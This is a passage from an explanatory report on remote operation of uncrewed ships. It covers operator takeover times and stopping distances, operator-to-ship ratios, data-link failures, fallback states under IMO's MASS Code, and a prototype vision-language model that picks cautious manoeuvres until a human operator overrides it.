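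Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective and one rated it as ineffective. For the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment, 18 chose effective and 11 ineffective. An officer can point at another ship's light and say that the ship has changed course twice in the last five minutes. A ROC operator has nobody aboard an uncrewed ship to do this and starts with the alarms and messages, which fewer of the masters rated as effective.

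The survey sampled only a tiny fraction of the world's masters. Its figures are also less reliable because they come from memories of stressful events, and people are not very good at remembering how long short periods lasted.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 20 seconds and three minutes arises because the masters had to walk to the bridge, whereas an operator may already be at the desk. Wróbel and colleagues did not ask about the walk separately, so we cannot subtract it. If it took a minute, the masters still needed about two minutes to understand what was happening, several times the figure for inland vessels.

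The two groups also did different tasks. A simplified scenario might contain one hazard and an obvious response, while a master may arrive to find crossing traffic, a failed radar and an anxious third officer. The end of a takeover is also hard to define, because an operator can have control of the rudder well before knowing where to steer. If one experiment stops timing at the first movement of the controls and another at a correct decision, their results will differ even if the participants behave identically.

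Some researchers measure awareness directly instead of inferring it from the time taken. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues used the SAGAT technique, in which the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks the participant where the other ships are and what they will do next. This can identify operators who took control quickly but misunderstood the situation, though the interruption is artificial. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats standard ways of testing remote operators and comparing them with navigators on board as still to be developed.

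Simulators leave out several things that would probably slow people down at work. Participants expect something to happen because they know they are in a study. They have no other work to finish, no lives are at risk if they make a mistake, and the simulated cameras may give a clearer picture than real ones. However, participants can also be slower than they would be at work, because they are new to the equipment and have not spent months learning how the ship behaves.

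In practice, takeovers may also differ from the ones designers have in mind. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* draws on interviews with nine technology designers and five navigators on two partly automated ferries, and on observation of the work on one of them. The navigators saw themselves as a backup, taking control whenever the situation seemed to call for it. The designers gave little weight to the navigators' on-the-spot skills except in the most controlled takeovers. An experiment in which an alarm leads to an orderly transfer of control tests the kind of takeover the designers had in mind.

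Newer trials have not closed this gap. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), a Newcastle University study, tested whether 60 seafarers, a large sample for this field, could recognise and diagnose a failing autopilot. However, they stood watch on a simulated bridge, not in a ROC.

Schipper and Hijdra studied records of real transfers of control, which a supplier gave them from a 95.6-metre cargo vessel on the Rhine. The records covered 14 handovers and about seven hours of remote control between September 2024 and March 2025. Six seemed to be brief system tests, which left eight. The researchers examined the three minutes before and after each one for sudden changes of rudder or engine power. Several such changes just after a handover could mean that the new operator saw the situation differently from the previous one. Schipper and Hijdra acknowledge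 that eight handovers are far too few to estimate how often this happens. But the method is inexpensive and doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and companies could apply it to every transfer of control using data that ships are already expected to keep under the MASS Code.

### From seconds to metres

A ship at 12 knots covers about 6.2 metres per second. In 20 seconds it travels 123 metres, in 60 seconds 370 metres and in three minutes 1,110 metres. If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap closes twice as fast.

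After the operator gives a command, the ship still needs distance to turn or stop. IMO's 2002 manoeuvrability standards set upper limits on this distance for ships of 100 metres or more. With the rudder hard over, a ship should move forward no more than 4.5 times its length before it has turned 90 degrees. In an emergency stop from near full speed, it should normally stop within 15 lengths. For a ship of 134 metres, the length of the Japanese container ship *Genbu*, these limits are about 600 and 2,010 metres. The table adds them to the distance the ship travels before the operator gives the command.

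| Time until the command | Distance the ship travels | Two ships head-on close by | Forward distance including a 90-degree turn | Distance including a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 123 m | 247 m | up to 730 m | up to 2,130 m |
| 60 seconds | 370 m | 740 m | up to 970 m | up to 2,380 m |
| 3 minutes | 1,110 m | 2,220 m | up to 1,710 m | up to 3,120 m |

Many ships do better than these limits, and a ship whose full speed is well above 12 knots should stop in a shorter distance from 12 knots. Even so, the table shows that a faster response matters most when takeover is slow. If takeover takes 20 seconds, the turn accounts for most of the forward distance, and a faster operator would gain little. If it takes three minutes, the ship covers nearly two thirds of the forward distance before the operator acts.

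If the two ships are head-on and one nautical mile apart, they meet in 150 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to take over has 130 seconds left to act, one who needs a minute has 90, and one who needs three minutes takes control 30 seconds after the collision.

The operator doesn't have to complete a 90-degree turn to pass clear. Under COLREG the other ship should turn to starboard as well, but a cautious designer would not count on that. If a 90-degree turn takes two minutes and the other ship holds its course, the alert has to come when the ships are about 0.9 nautical miles apart for an operator who needs 20 seconds to respond, 1.1 miles for one who needs a minute, and 1.9 miles for one who needs three minutes.

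Radar should normally detect a large ship well beyond two miles, but it may detect a wooden boat in high waves, or a vessel hidden behind an island, much later. Earlier alerts help with the large ship, but the further ahead the software has to predict, the more often it will alert the operator to encounters that would have resolved without intervention.

The faster a ship is moving, the farther it travels before the person taking over understands the situation. Nine of the 47 masters told Wróbel and colleagues that in an emergency they could be on the bridge and aware of the situation within five minutes. At 18 knots, which the researchers took as representative of container ships, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

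### Which failures can a person ashore stop?

These distances assume that an alert comes. In 2020, Øie and colleagues examined what happens when it doesn't, using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it. Their tree started from a failure to avoid a collision. They imagined three identical uncrewed ships on a route between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark, with one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore. Most of the hazards in the tree came from a two-day workshop in October 2019 with people from EMSA, the Norwegian maritime administration and the shipping industry.

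Four of the tree's five main branches follow the steps of avoiding a collision: detecting an object, analysing the situation, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. In each, the navigation system can fail, and the operator can fail to make up for it, either because they do not notice or because they notice but cannot do the job themselves. The fifth branch is the loss of supervision from shore.

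A person ashore may be least able to help with detection. If the software misses a small pleasure craft, it raises no alarm, and the operator would have to spot the boat unprompted while monitoring two other ships. Even an alert may not be enough. Øie and colleagues describe a radar echo that appears faintly in high seas and then vanishes, leaving the operator to search a large area of rough water by camera.

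In the **analysis** branch, the operator's chances depend on whether the software detects that it has a problem. If it can't classify an object, it can alert the operator and show where to look, and the operator may then be able to tell a fishing buoy from a person in the water. A wrong classification is more dangerous because the software raises no alert and bases the rest of its analysis on the mistake, for example when it classifies a vessel engaged in fishing as an ordinary cargo ship.

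Planning fails when the software gives the wrong weight to different COLREG rules, which were written for people and are hard to express in numbers. An operator could well find a better manoeuvre if the alert comes early. Designers have to decide in advance how doubtful a plan must be before the system alerts the operator. If they set the threshold too high, the alert comes when the ships are already close.

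In the **execution** branch, the operator has the least time and the most to do. If the ship fails to carry out a sound plan at close quarters, the operator has to identify the surrounding vessels, work out their intentions and make a new plan before steering. Taking control may not help if the cause is mechanical. For example, the operator can't move a jammed rudder either, unless the ship has a separate emergency steering system.

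During a **loss of supervision**, nobody in the ROC can intervene because the operators are cut off from the ship or absent. Causes include power cuts, frozen software, a lost data link, lunch breaks, sudden illness and evacuation of the building. Øie and colleagues considered ordinary absences far more likely than evacuations unless the centre regulates such absences. A second workstation elsewhere could restore control. Otherwise, the ship must reach a safe state by itself.

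The tree contains no probabilities because Øie and colleagues had no valid data for them and did not trust expert judgement to supply reliable ones. It therefore shows where a person could step in, but not how often they would succeed. It also predates the MASS Code and several years of progress in image recognition. Better software should miss fewer boats, but operators will still get no alarm for the ones it misses, so this part of the analysis still applies.

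### Gaining time for the operator

One response is to have the ship act cautiously while the operator gets oriented. Christensen and colleagues built a trial system, Semantic Lookout, to do this. It addresses hazards that depend on what something means, such as a flag showing that divers are in the water or a boat on fire. Conventional collision avoidance software treats a burning boat as an obstacle of a certain size and can pass it much too closely.

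A fast monitor first checks the camera image for anything unusual and alerts the ROC if it finds something. The software then identifies the water in the image and draws a few short, numbered paths across it. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, picks one of these paths or the option to hold position. The vessel follows that choice until the operator moves the joystick, which overrides it immediately. The model can't create a new route or change the voyage plan.

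On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower models. That is fast enough to be useful if a human needs 20 seconds or more to take over. The system's choices matched human judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and it kept the vessel further from fires. Christensen and colleagues also ran the whole sequence on the water, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

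This is encouraging for a prototype, but 40 scenes are few, and a system that uses only cameras has the same trouble with fog as the operator. Holding position also suits the team's vessel, whose thrusters can keep it in place, better than a loaded cargo ship at 12 knots. Schipper and Hijdra, who studied inland vessels and were mainly concerned with a complete loss of the data connection, are more cautious. They conclude that until such a vessel has a reliable fallback, a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time.

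## How many ships can one operator watch?

Moving a navigator from the bridge to a desk saves little if that person still looks after only one ship, because staffing the desk for all 168 hours of the week takes four or five full-time employees. The saving comes from having the same people look after several ships. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, describe a company whose business case for its ROC depended largely on cutting crew costs, which it put at 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes. As long as the rules also require a crew on board, the company pays for both that crew and the staff ashore.

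Cargo ships depend on this saving more than survey vessels do. *Reach Remote 1* does work that used to take a much larger offshore ship, cutting emissions by 90 per cent and crew by 75 per cent, according to Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. Companies can't shrink a container ship in the same way because it has to carry the containers, but they can change its design somewhat. MUNIN's *Quantitative assessment*, from an EU project that developed a concept for an uncrewed bulk carrier between 2012 and 2015, forecasts benefits from design changes in addition to the crew savings, though with a high level of uncertainty.

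### The ratios on offer

MUNIN's figure was one operator for six ships, but the control centre would also need other staff. In *Control centre for unmanned ships*, Rødseth (2014) lists five operators, a supervisor, a relief operator with a separate workstation, an engineer and a captain for every 30 ships. That is nine people on duty, or 3.3 ships per person. The project was also based on easy conditions, with bulk carriers making long, slow ocean passages and a team boarding each ship before it approached port. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) explains that an operator would have fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one during mooring.

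Frequent docking limits how many ferries one person can watch. One ferry company told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ferries, which is at most two ships per person. Crossings on such routes often take 10 to 30 minutes. If six ferries each take 20 minutes to cross and spend 10 minutes in port, one of them docks every five minutes on average.

The Norwegian trial with three ships moved only the chief engineer's work ashore, so it does not test either plan. For small survey vessels, *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* in Marine Technology News describes a shift from one operator per vessel to one operator for several. It warns of cognitive overload but gives no ratio of vessels to operators.

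MUNIN tried out its own figure of six ships per operator. MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015), in *Final Report*, describe a workstation with a dashboard for each ship, made up of nine panels that each showed a green, yellow or red flag. In the first two rounds, participants dealt with one event on one ship at a time. In the third, in May 2015, the researchers set off several alerts at once on one or two ships and added distractions such as radio calls. Participants generally prioritised well, but had to concentrate harder.

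The researchers remained confident that one person could safely monitor six ships, but they rated the claim that this would still work with two simultaneous events as "inconclusive due to limited data analysis". Six is therefore better read as a design assumption than as a measured limit. In the later Norwegian experiment with simulated vessels, people did worse with three vessels than with one.

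### Long, quiet watches

MacKinnon and colleagues note that the operator does nothing but monitor all day if everything goes to plan. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the problems with such jobs "ironies of automation". Automation works best when the workload is light and the task is routine, but it can add to the operator's work when something unusual happens. It also leaves the difficult cases to a person who has had little recent practice.

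Man and Persson visited ferries and control centres and interviewed 44 maritime professionals, 27 of them with a background in navigation. Participants often mentioned boredom and wandering minds as risks of watching the same short crossing over and over. Some of this was prediction, since many of the centres they had in mind are still under development. In the Norwegian experiment, half an hour of monitoring barely affected performance, but that may not hold after six hours.

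Operators' skills may also fade. Porathe doubts that operators who have lost the skill of manoeuvring a ship could steer one entirely by hand. He suggests that they set the ship's heading and speed, or drag points on its planned route, and have a joystick for emergencies. MUNIN's test of remote manoeuvring failed mainly because the operators were not familiar enough with how the ship handled and because the software had limited functions. An operator with six different ships would have to remember how each one handles.

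Automation can also surprise people who work with it every day. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the engine control room of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* received 18 alarms about low lubricating oil, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, automatic protection shut down the generators and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board. It came within about a ship's length of grounding before the engine crew restored power.

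Porathe, who wrote before the final accident report came out, argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. The engineers on *Viking Sky* had one ship's alarms to interpret, and an operator watching six ships would find it even harder to recognize a warning in 18 alarms that had cleared themselves.

### Alarms from several ships

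Many alarms deserve little attention. On one hybrid ferry, engineers told Man and Persson that nearly half the alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. An engineer who works on one ferry can learn which sensor to distrust, but an operator watching six has to remember which sensors to distrust on each ship. In one ROC, the operator also had to find information on up to 13 screens.

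Experienced mariners worried about what researchers call the carryover effect, in which an operator applies what they know about one ship to another. For example, an operator might think the tanker ahead has agreed to give way, when a different tanker had agreed to give way to another of the operator's ships.

Simpler displays should help. Workboat365 reports that the company running the centre in Horten is working with Kongsberg on "traffic light" displays that need little attention. These give an operator less to read, but the light stays green if the software does not detect the problem.

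### When two ships need help at once

Suppose one operator watches six ships, and each needs attention for 15 minutes every 10 hours, or 2.5 per cent of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. If the ships' problems are independent, then while the operator is handling one ship, each of the other five has a 97.5 per cent chance of not needing attention. The chance that none of the five needs it is 0.975⁵, or 0.881, so the chance that at least one does is about 12 per cent.

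The table gives the same calculation for smaller fleets. An overlap occurs when one ship needs attention while the operator is busy with another.

| Ships per operator | Attention needed in 10 hours | Chance that another ship also needs attention | Average time between overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 2.5% | 200 hours |
| 3 | 45 minutes | 4.9% | 68 hours |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 7.3% | 34 hours |
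| 6 | 90 minutes | 12% | 14 hours |

Going from three ships to six makes overlaps nearly five times as frequent, because more ships can need help and the operator is busy more of the time. At a desk staffed around the clock, six ships would produce about 12 overlaps a week. Most would probably be harmless, for example because one of the two problems was a faulty sensor that could wait.

The result depends heavily on the invented figures. Porathe thinks mature autonomous ships must run under automatic control 99 per cent of the time. If they did, the 12 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent. If switching between ships added five minutes to every event, it would rise to about 16 per cent.

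Adding ships does little to relieve boredom either. With six ships, the operator in this example still spends about 85 per cent of the shift only watching.

### When the problems have the same cause

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that each ship needs attention independently of the others. Under that assumption, all six ships would need attention at the same moment for less than a hundredth of a second per year. But ships that share an operator may well sail in the same region and run the same software, so several could need attention at once.

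A storm could affect all six ships for hours. If each ship then needed 15 minutes of attention every hour, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one other ship needed help while the operator was busy with the first. Together, the ships would need 90 minutes of work per hour, more than one person can do. A faulty software update could cause trouble on every ship that had installed it. A power cut at the centre would interrupt supervision of the whole fleet, however many operators were in the room.

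*Viking Sky* had four generators, and Porathe remarks that nobody had expected the same failure in all of them at once. Multiplying the four small probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would have given a chance close to zero.

A company could reduce the risk by giving each operator ships with different software on different routes, but the operator would then have more to learn and probably more to mix up.

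### What the MASS Code requires of the centre

IMO left the maximum number of ships per operator to the approval process instead of setting it in the Code's provisions on manning and alerts. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks (paragraph 5.9.4). Without it, if the separate manning documents for six ships each required one operator, the centre could count the same person for all six.

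Manning decisions should take account of degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. The Code does not specify whether a centre must be able to handle two emergencies at once, so flag states could reach different answers for the same centre.

If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval (paragraph 6.4.2). The second ship is only an example, and later additions can matter more. With the invented figures above, the sixth ship adds more than four times as many overlaps as the second.

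Under Chapter 13, a workstation that shows alerts for several ships should sort them by ship, which probably makes carryover less likely. It should also let the operator pass the alerts of selected ships to another workstation. Abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should count as alarms, which call for immediate attention. This is sensible because a small fault that appears on three ships within a minute may be the first sign of a shared cause, such as a bad software update. Failures of the centre's own power, software and communications should also raise alerts.

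When dedicated operators take control of a ship in an emergency, somebody else has to watch the rest of the fleet. The Code's chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for. If two of a master's ships had emergencies at the same time, the master could not be dedicated to both, and a replacement might not have time to get to know either ship before taking over.

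### Small fleets and backup teams

Companies mostly plan to call in more people when demands on an operator overlap. Krogness reports that under the Norwegian plans, responsibility passes to another remote crew if several ships have problems at once. One centre that Man and Persson visited already has a backup operator, who takes over monitoring the whole fleet when the first is busy with a critical event on one vessel. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile with larger fleets.

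Sharing one backup operator makes sense on ordinary days. If five operators each had six ships, as MUNIN proposed, the invented figures would give one overlap somewhere in the room about every 2.8 hours. The backup could handle all of these and be busy less than 10 per cent of the time. In a storm that affected all 30 ships, one backup would make little difference.

The relief operator also starts without knowing what has been happening. In MUNIN's plan, operators would brief the captain or engineer who came to help, but an operator who is avoiding a collision cannot also brief a colleague on five other ships. It is probably better to keep the ship in trouble and hand over the ships without problems, as long as the handover happens before a second ship needs attention.

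A more ambitious idea is to stop assigning ships to particular operators. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes that a group of operators share a fleet while an algorithm distributes tasks according to each person's workload. This assumes that the ships no longer need permanent supervision and need human help only in extreme and very rare situations. The arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the MASS Code if it left nobody ready to take over a given ship.

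Scheduling can address both boredom and overload. Porathe suggests mixing port entries and narrow passages with open-ocean work in each shift, and changing the number of ships per operator accordingly. The ships' software would adapt its behaviour to the operator's expected response time at each stage. MacKinnon and colleagues imagine centres around the world passing ships to one another so that whoever is in charge works in daylight, though this would add handovers.

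The evidence so far supports two or three ships per operator, with a shared backup. Ships would need help at the same time much less often than with six per operator, and the operator could get to know each ship well. The savings would be smaller, and some routes might be unprofitable. A company that wants a higher ratio should first record how often its ships need help, how long each case takes and how often cases overlap, including in bad weather. The Norwegian trials could supply these figures for engineers, but not yet for navigators.

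## What does the ship do when the connection fails or nobody responds?

A remote operator can supervise a ship only while data passes in both directions. If the connection fails halfway between Herøya and Brevik, the container ship is making seven knots with nobody aboard, and what it does next depends on what its designers prepared. The same is largely true if the connection works but nobody in the ROC responds to an alert.

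### How the data travels

Near the coast, a ship can use the mobile network, which usually has plenty of capacity and adds a delay of tens of milliseconds. Coverage thins out offshore and can disappear behind an island or the steep side of a fjord.

Farther out, the ship needs satellites. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and come down, so a command and the ship's reply take almost half a second before any equipment delay, and usually more than 0.6 seconds in practice. With satellites in low orbit, at about 550 kilometres, the round trip typically takes less than a tenth of a second. But each satellite is overhead for only a few minutes, so the link keeps switching between them, and a crane or cliff that hides part of the sky can interrupt it.

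A ship can also send data to shore directly by radio. VDES, a digital system for ships, carries at most about 300 kilobits per second, which is enough for a new route or an order to stop but not for live video from several cameras.

At 10 knots, a ship travels about three metres during a signal's 0.6-second round trip. The operator's actual delay is longer, because the cameras compress the pictures and the computers ashore hold them briefly to smooth playback. Upload capacity can also be a problem, because a remotely operated ship mostly sends data and many commercial services upload much more slowly than they download.

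There is little evidence on how often these links fail on remotely operated ships. Schipper and Hijdra had too little data on reliability to estimate probabilities for inland vessels. A single availability figure would also not show how long each failure lasts. A link that fails for ten minutes once a week is available 99.9 per cent of the time, and so is one that drops out for a second every 17 minutes. A one-second gap needs no response, but the ship needs a plan for a ten-minute one.

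Under the MASS Code, the record attached to each ROC's certificate describes the quality of service that the flag state has accepted, and the company has to monitor the connection against its stated requirements. The Code itself sets no limits for delay, bandwidth or the length of an outage. A single failure should not reduce capacity, so a ship that depends on one satellite antenna would probably not comply. Even with two links, one fault can disable both if they share a mast, a power supply or a router in the ROC.

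### What to drop first

Suppose the container ship sends eight video streams of 4 megabits per second each, a radar picture that needs 2, and alarms, position and engine readings that together need 0.2. These figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic. The ship is sending 34.2 megabits per second in total when the link weakens and can carry only 5 megabits per second.

If the equipment treats all data alike, a fire alarm shares the link with eight camera pictures and may arrive late, although it needs almost no capacity. If the equipment ranks the data, it sends the alarms and readings first, then the radar picture, and uses the remaining 2.8 megabits for one camera at reduced quality. IMO requires such a ranking in the ship's concept of operations but lets the company choose the order.

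Commands and their confirmations should probably come first, followed by alarms and position. The rest of the order should change during the voyage. The forward camera matters most in the fairway, the side cameras matter more at the quay, and an engine-room camera may matter most if a smoke detector goes off. Under the Code, a company must set connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage, and it could set a ranking for each phase at the same time.

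Video needs by far the most capacity, so when the connection weakens, the operator loses the view before losing control. The joystick may still work when the picture is blurred or several seconds old. Schipper and Hijdra recommend overlapping camera views that leave no blind spots, which a ship cannot provide when only one of its eight cameras is still sending video. The company should therefore decide beforehand how poor the view may become before the operator must stop steering by hand.

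A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a blank screen because it may show an empty fairway that is no longer empty. The operator needs to see how old each picture is and whether the link is up.

### From a weak signal to a contingency plan

The MASS Code has a sequence for steadily worsening conditions. Suppose the container ship has a mobile link and a satellite link, and its operational envelope requires enough capacity for someone ashore to supervise it.

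In a **degraded state**, the mobile link has failed and the satellite has taken over with less capacity. Steering by video is now outside its operational design domain, but the autonomous navigation system works and the operator still receives radar and alarms, so the ship as a whole remains within its envelope. The ship should raise an alert because it has lost its spare link. This is the best time for the operator to slow down or head for a safer place, because a second failure would leave the operator unable to do either.

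**Departure from the operational envelope.** If the satellite link fails as well, the ship needs a preset limit on how long it waits before treating the silence as an outage. The Code gives no figure, so someone has to choose one in advance. With a five-second limit, the ship might stop every time it passes under a bridge, while a two-minute limit would let it travel 430 metres unsupervised at seven knots.

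A company could try to avoid the problem by defining the envelope to allow longer connection gaps, for instance on a stretch of coast known to have poor coverage. The ship would then be operating normally without contact. This would be hard to reconcile with the Code's provisions on human oversight, since nobody ashore could take over.

If the connection fails or nobody responds, the ship carries out a predefined response, which covers how it enters a fallback state, stays there safely and eventually recovers. IMO wants this response to be testable and to avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. The machinery should tolerate the loss of the connection, and the power supply should be able to maintain the fallback state. If the risk assessment shows a need, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

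If the ship loses all contact, it can't notify its operators that it has entered a fallback state, so they have to work out what it is doing. The record attached to the ship's safety certificate helps, because it lists the fallback states, the conditions for entering each one and any order of priority among them. For example, if operators know that the ship is set to slow down after 30 seconds without contact and head for a waiting area after two minutes, they can at least tell others where to expect it.

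If the ship cannot stay in its fallback state, perhaps because its anchor drags, the company activates a contingency plan. Without a connection, people ashore can't operate anything on board, so the plan has to rely on what they can do from outside, such as warning nearby traffic or sending a tug.

The emergency continues for a time after the connection returns, because the operator has missed everything that happened during the outage and needs time to catch up. If the ship left its fallback state automatically as soon as the signal came back, that would therefore be risky.

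### When the connection cannot be trusted

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. The ship's systems may register it as an ordinary outage, but it can affect several links and satellite positioning at once. The ship may then lose track of its position just when it needs to follow a route by itself. Designers who plan for the loss of the link and the loss of positioning only as separate failures would miss this case.

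If intruders have compromised the ROC, the ship should stop accepting its commands, even if the connection works perfectly. IMO calls for early detection of a breach and a separate mechanism that safely cuts off the ROC's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state unless another control location can take over. The original ROC may reconnect only after someone has confirmed that it is secure.

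Using this mechanism also cuts off the legitimate operators, so whoever decides whether to use it may hesitate if the ship is in a busy strait and its fallback state is poor. A good fallback state therefore also makes it easier to respond to a breach.

### Where each fallback state creates a new danger

No fallback state is safe everywhere. The table compares the main options in three kinds of water.

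| Fallback state | Open sea | Narrow channel | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Gains time, but wind and waves have more effect on the heading | The rudder grips less, and the current may push the ship towards the bank | Ships behind have to slow down or overtake |
| Hold position | Possible only with suitable thrusters | Blocks part of the channel | Other ships have to turn away, perhaps towards each other |
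| Anchor | The water is usually too deep | The ship may swing across the channel or damage a cable | The ship becomes a fixed obstacle |
| Follow a safe route | Often the best choice if the sensors work | Keeps the channel clear but leaves little room for error | Software handles every encounter without human supervision |

A typical cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder can't hold position for long, even though that sounds like the most cautious choice. Once it has stopped, it has almost no control over its heading and drifts with the wind and current.

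The ship has to lose nearly all its speed before it anchors, or the weight of the moving ship may break the chain. IMO requires anchoring equipment that software or a remote operator can activate in a fallback state. This equipment can drop the anchor, but something still has to check that it holds. COLREG also requires ships to avoid anchoring in narrow channels where circumstances allow, so a ship that anchors in the fairway to Brevik to escape one danger might create another.

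Following a safe route keeps the ship under control and can take it to a place where stopping causes less trouble, but it requires working sensors, steering and collision avoidance. These may all still work if only the connection has failed. But if the ship is in a fallback state because its radar has failed, following a route could be the worst option. The choice should therefore depend on what has failed as well as on where the ship is. If the container ship loses contact in the fairway, it could slow down, continue to a waiting area outside the main traffic and anchor there.

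Some evidence suggests that stopping is often the wrong choice near a hazard. Christensen and colleagues asked people which manoeuvres were acceptable in 40 harbour scenes, and holding position had enough support to count as acceptable in only 18. The researchers chose the scenes because they were difficult, so the proportion is a poor guide to ordinary voyages.

A ship can also enter a fallback state unnecessarily. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, a project on how people ashore can make autonomous ships safer, points out that a ship can cause a collision if wrong information or a system fault makes it deviate from its plan. For example, a faulty sensor might make the container ship brake in front of a ferry. An operator who could see that the water ahead was empty might recognise the mistake, but not during an outage.

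### Ten minutes without contact

In a ten-minute loss of connection, an uncrewed ship travelling at 10 knots covers 1.67 nautical miles (3.1 kilometres). If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap between them closes by 3.3 nautical miles, so the two could meet before contact returns if they were within that distance when the connection failed.

Losing the connection may not matter much on open sea with little traffic. If the navigation system still works, the ship can continue slowly along its route and avoid the occasional vessel. The main risk is a second failure that nobody ashore can see.

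In a narrow channel, the ship has to follow its track over the ground, because a current can push it sideways even if it holds the same compass heading. If it only held its heading, a one-knot current from the side would push it 310 metres off its line in ten minutes. Starting from the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, its centre would cross the edge after about three and a quarter minutes, and its side would cross sooner.

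In dense traffic, the ship might slow to four knots after one minute. Ignoring the time it takes to lose speed, it would then cover about 0.8 miles instead of 1.7. But a ship half a mile behind, making 12 knots, would catch up in less than four minutes. COLREG requires an overtaking ship to keep clear, but its officer first has to notice that the ship ahead has slowed.

The ship is also without effective supervision for longer than the outage lasts. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation after the picture returns, a ten-minute outage leaves the ship without effective supervision for 13 minutes. At an unchanged speed, it would travel 2.2 miles in that time.

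### Why MARIN wants someone in the wheelhouse

In all these examples, the ship can still keep a lookout and steer itself. Many remotely controlled inland vessels can't, which is why Schipper and Hijdra considered a total loss of connection so serious. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the main Dutch waterways, commissioned their study at the end of 2024 to find out what could go wrong when a skipper ashore takes over the steering.

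The researchers first listed everything a skipper in the wheelhouse has to achieve, then worked out how each task would change if someone did it from a ROC. They observed remote navigation in the port of Rotterdam twice, once on board and once in the ROC, using eye-tracking glasses. They also reviewed operating procedures and met shipping companies, pilots, government officials, a telecommunications specialist and a supplier of remote control systems. For each task, they asked how it could fail, whether the failure would defeat the purpose of the task, and whether the operator would notice in time.

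This produced eleven risk areas. The first three are poor voyage planning, poor briefing on the plan and a failed changeover of control between the wheelhouse and the ROC. The other eight concern inadequate monitoring of:

- the depth of water under the keel
- traffic
- obstacles
- the vessel's own position and progress
- the weather
- other conditions, such as the limits that bridges and locks impose
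- steering and propulsion, including control of them
- fire detection systems

This list includes loss of connection as one of three scenarios under failed changeovers, because it amounts to a changeover that nobody has prepared. With most other failures, the operator has some backup. If a camera fails, for example, the radar may still show the traffic, and a difference between the two can reveal which one is wrong. A total loss of connection takes away all the operator's information and controls at once.

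Schipper and Hijdra expect a vessel that loses its link to be out of control, most likely still moving forward and perhaps still turning. They assume that a skipper elsewhere on board needs at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and regain control. In three minutes at 15 kilometres per hour, the vessel would travel 750 metres. If it kept turning at 10 degrees per minute, it would end up about 190 metres to one side of its original line, more than the width of many inland fairways.

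A track pilot would keep the vessel from turning, but they consider it an adequate fallback only if it can also detect and avoid other vessels, bridges and locks. If the vessel has no autonomous mode that can do this for long enough, they want a competent person in the wheelhouse throughout remote navigation.

Their advice on emergency buttons follows the same reasoning. The wheelhouse should have a button that ends remote control at once. The operator ashore should not have one unless the vessel then switches automatically to a safe autonomous mode, because pressing it while the wheelhouse is empty could leave nobody in control. Instead, the operator should have a quick way to call the skipper and should keep steering until someone on board takes over.

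The study's conclusion is a precaution that applies "unless proven otherwise", and the three minutes are an assumption. The study does not show that connections often fail, and much of its practical material came from one supplier, the only company then offering remote control on Dutch inland waters. But the argument does not depend on a precise failure rate, because even a rare outage at the wrong moment could cause a serious accident if the vessel cannot avoid a bridge by itself.

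The remedy is also less useful at sea, because a cargo ship with nobody aboard must rely on its software and has no one who can run to the wheelhouse, as even a reduced crew on an inland vessel can.

### When nobody answers

An operator may fail to respond even when the connection works, perhaps because they are ill or dealing with an emergency on another ship. Conventional ships have an alarm for a similar problem. It sounds on the bridge if the officer on watch does not react to a prompt within a set time, then alerts another officer or the master. A ROC could likewise pass an unanswered alert to a colleague, then to the master.

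The Code's provisions on fallback states and alerts do not specifically cover an operator who fails to respond. However, IMO requires the operational envelope to describe how people and systems divide the work. If the envelope assumes that a person is supervising the ship, the ship is arguably outside the envelope once that person stops responding. Designers should settle this explicitly by setting a time limit after which the ship acts.

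The University of York project's trials with maritime practitioners suggested that people might unfairly blame ROC operators when automation breaks down, even if the operators had no meaningful influence on the outcome. An operator who has lost the connection has no chance to act, unlike one who has missed an alert.

### Letting a model choose a cautious manoeuvre

A ship waiting for an operator to respond to an alert could do better than follow a fixed rule. In Semantic Lookout, a trial system by Christensen and colleagues, a vision-language model chooses between holding position and following one of up to 15 short paths. They published detailed results for three tests on images and one on the water.

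The images came from a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a flag that warns of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The researchers added the fires and signs with AI image editing.

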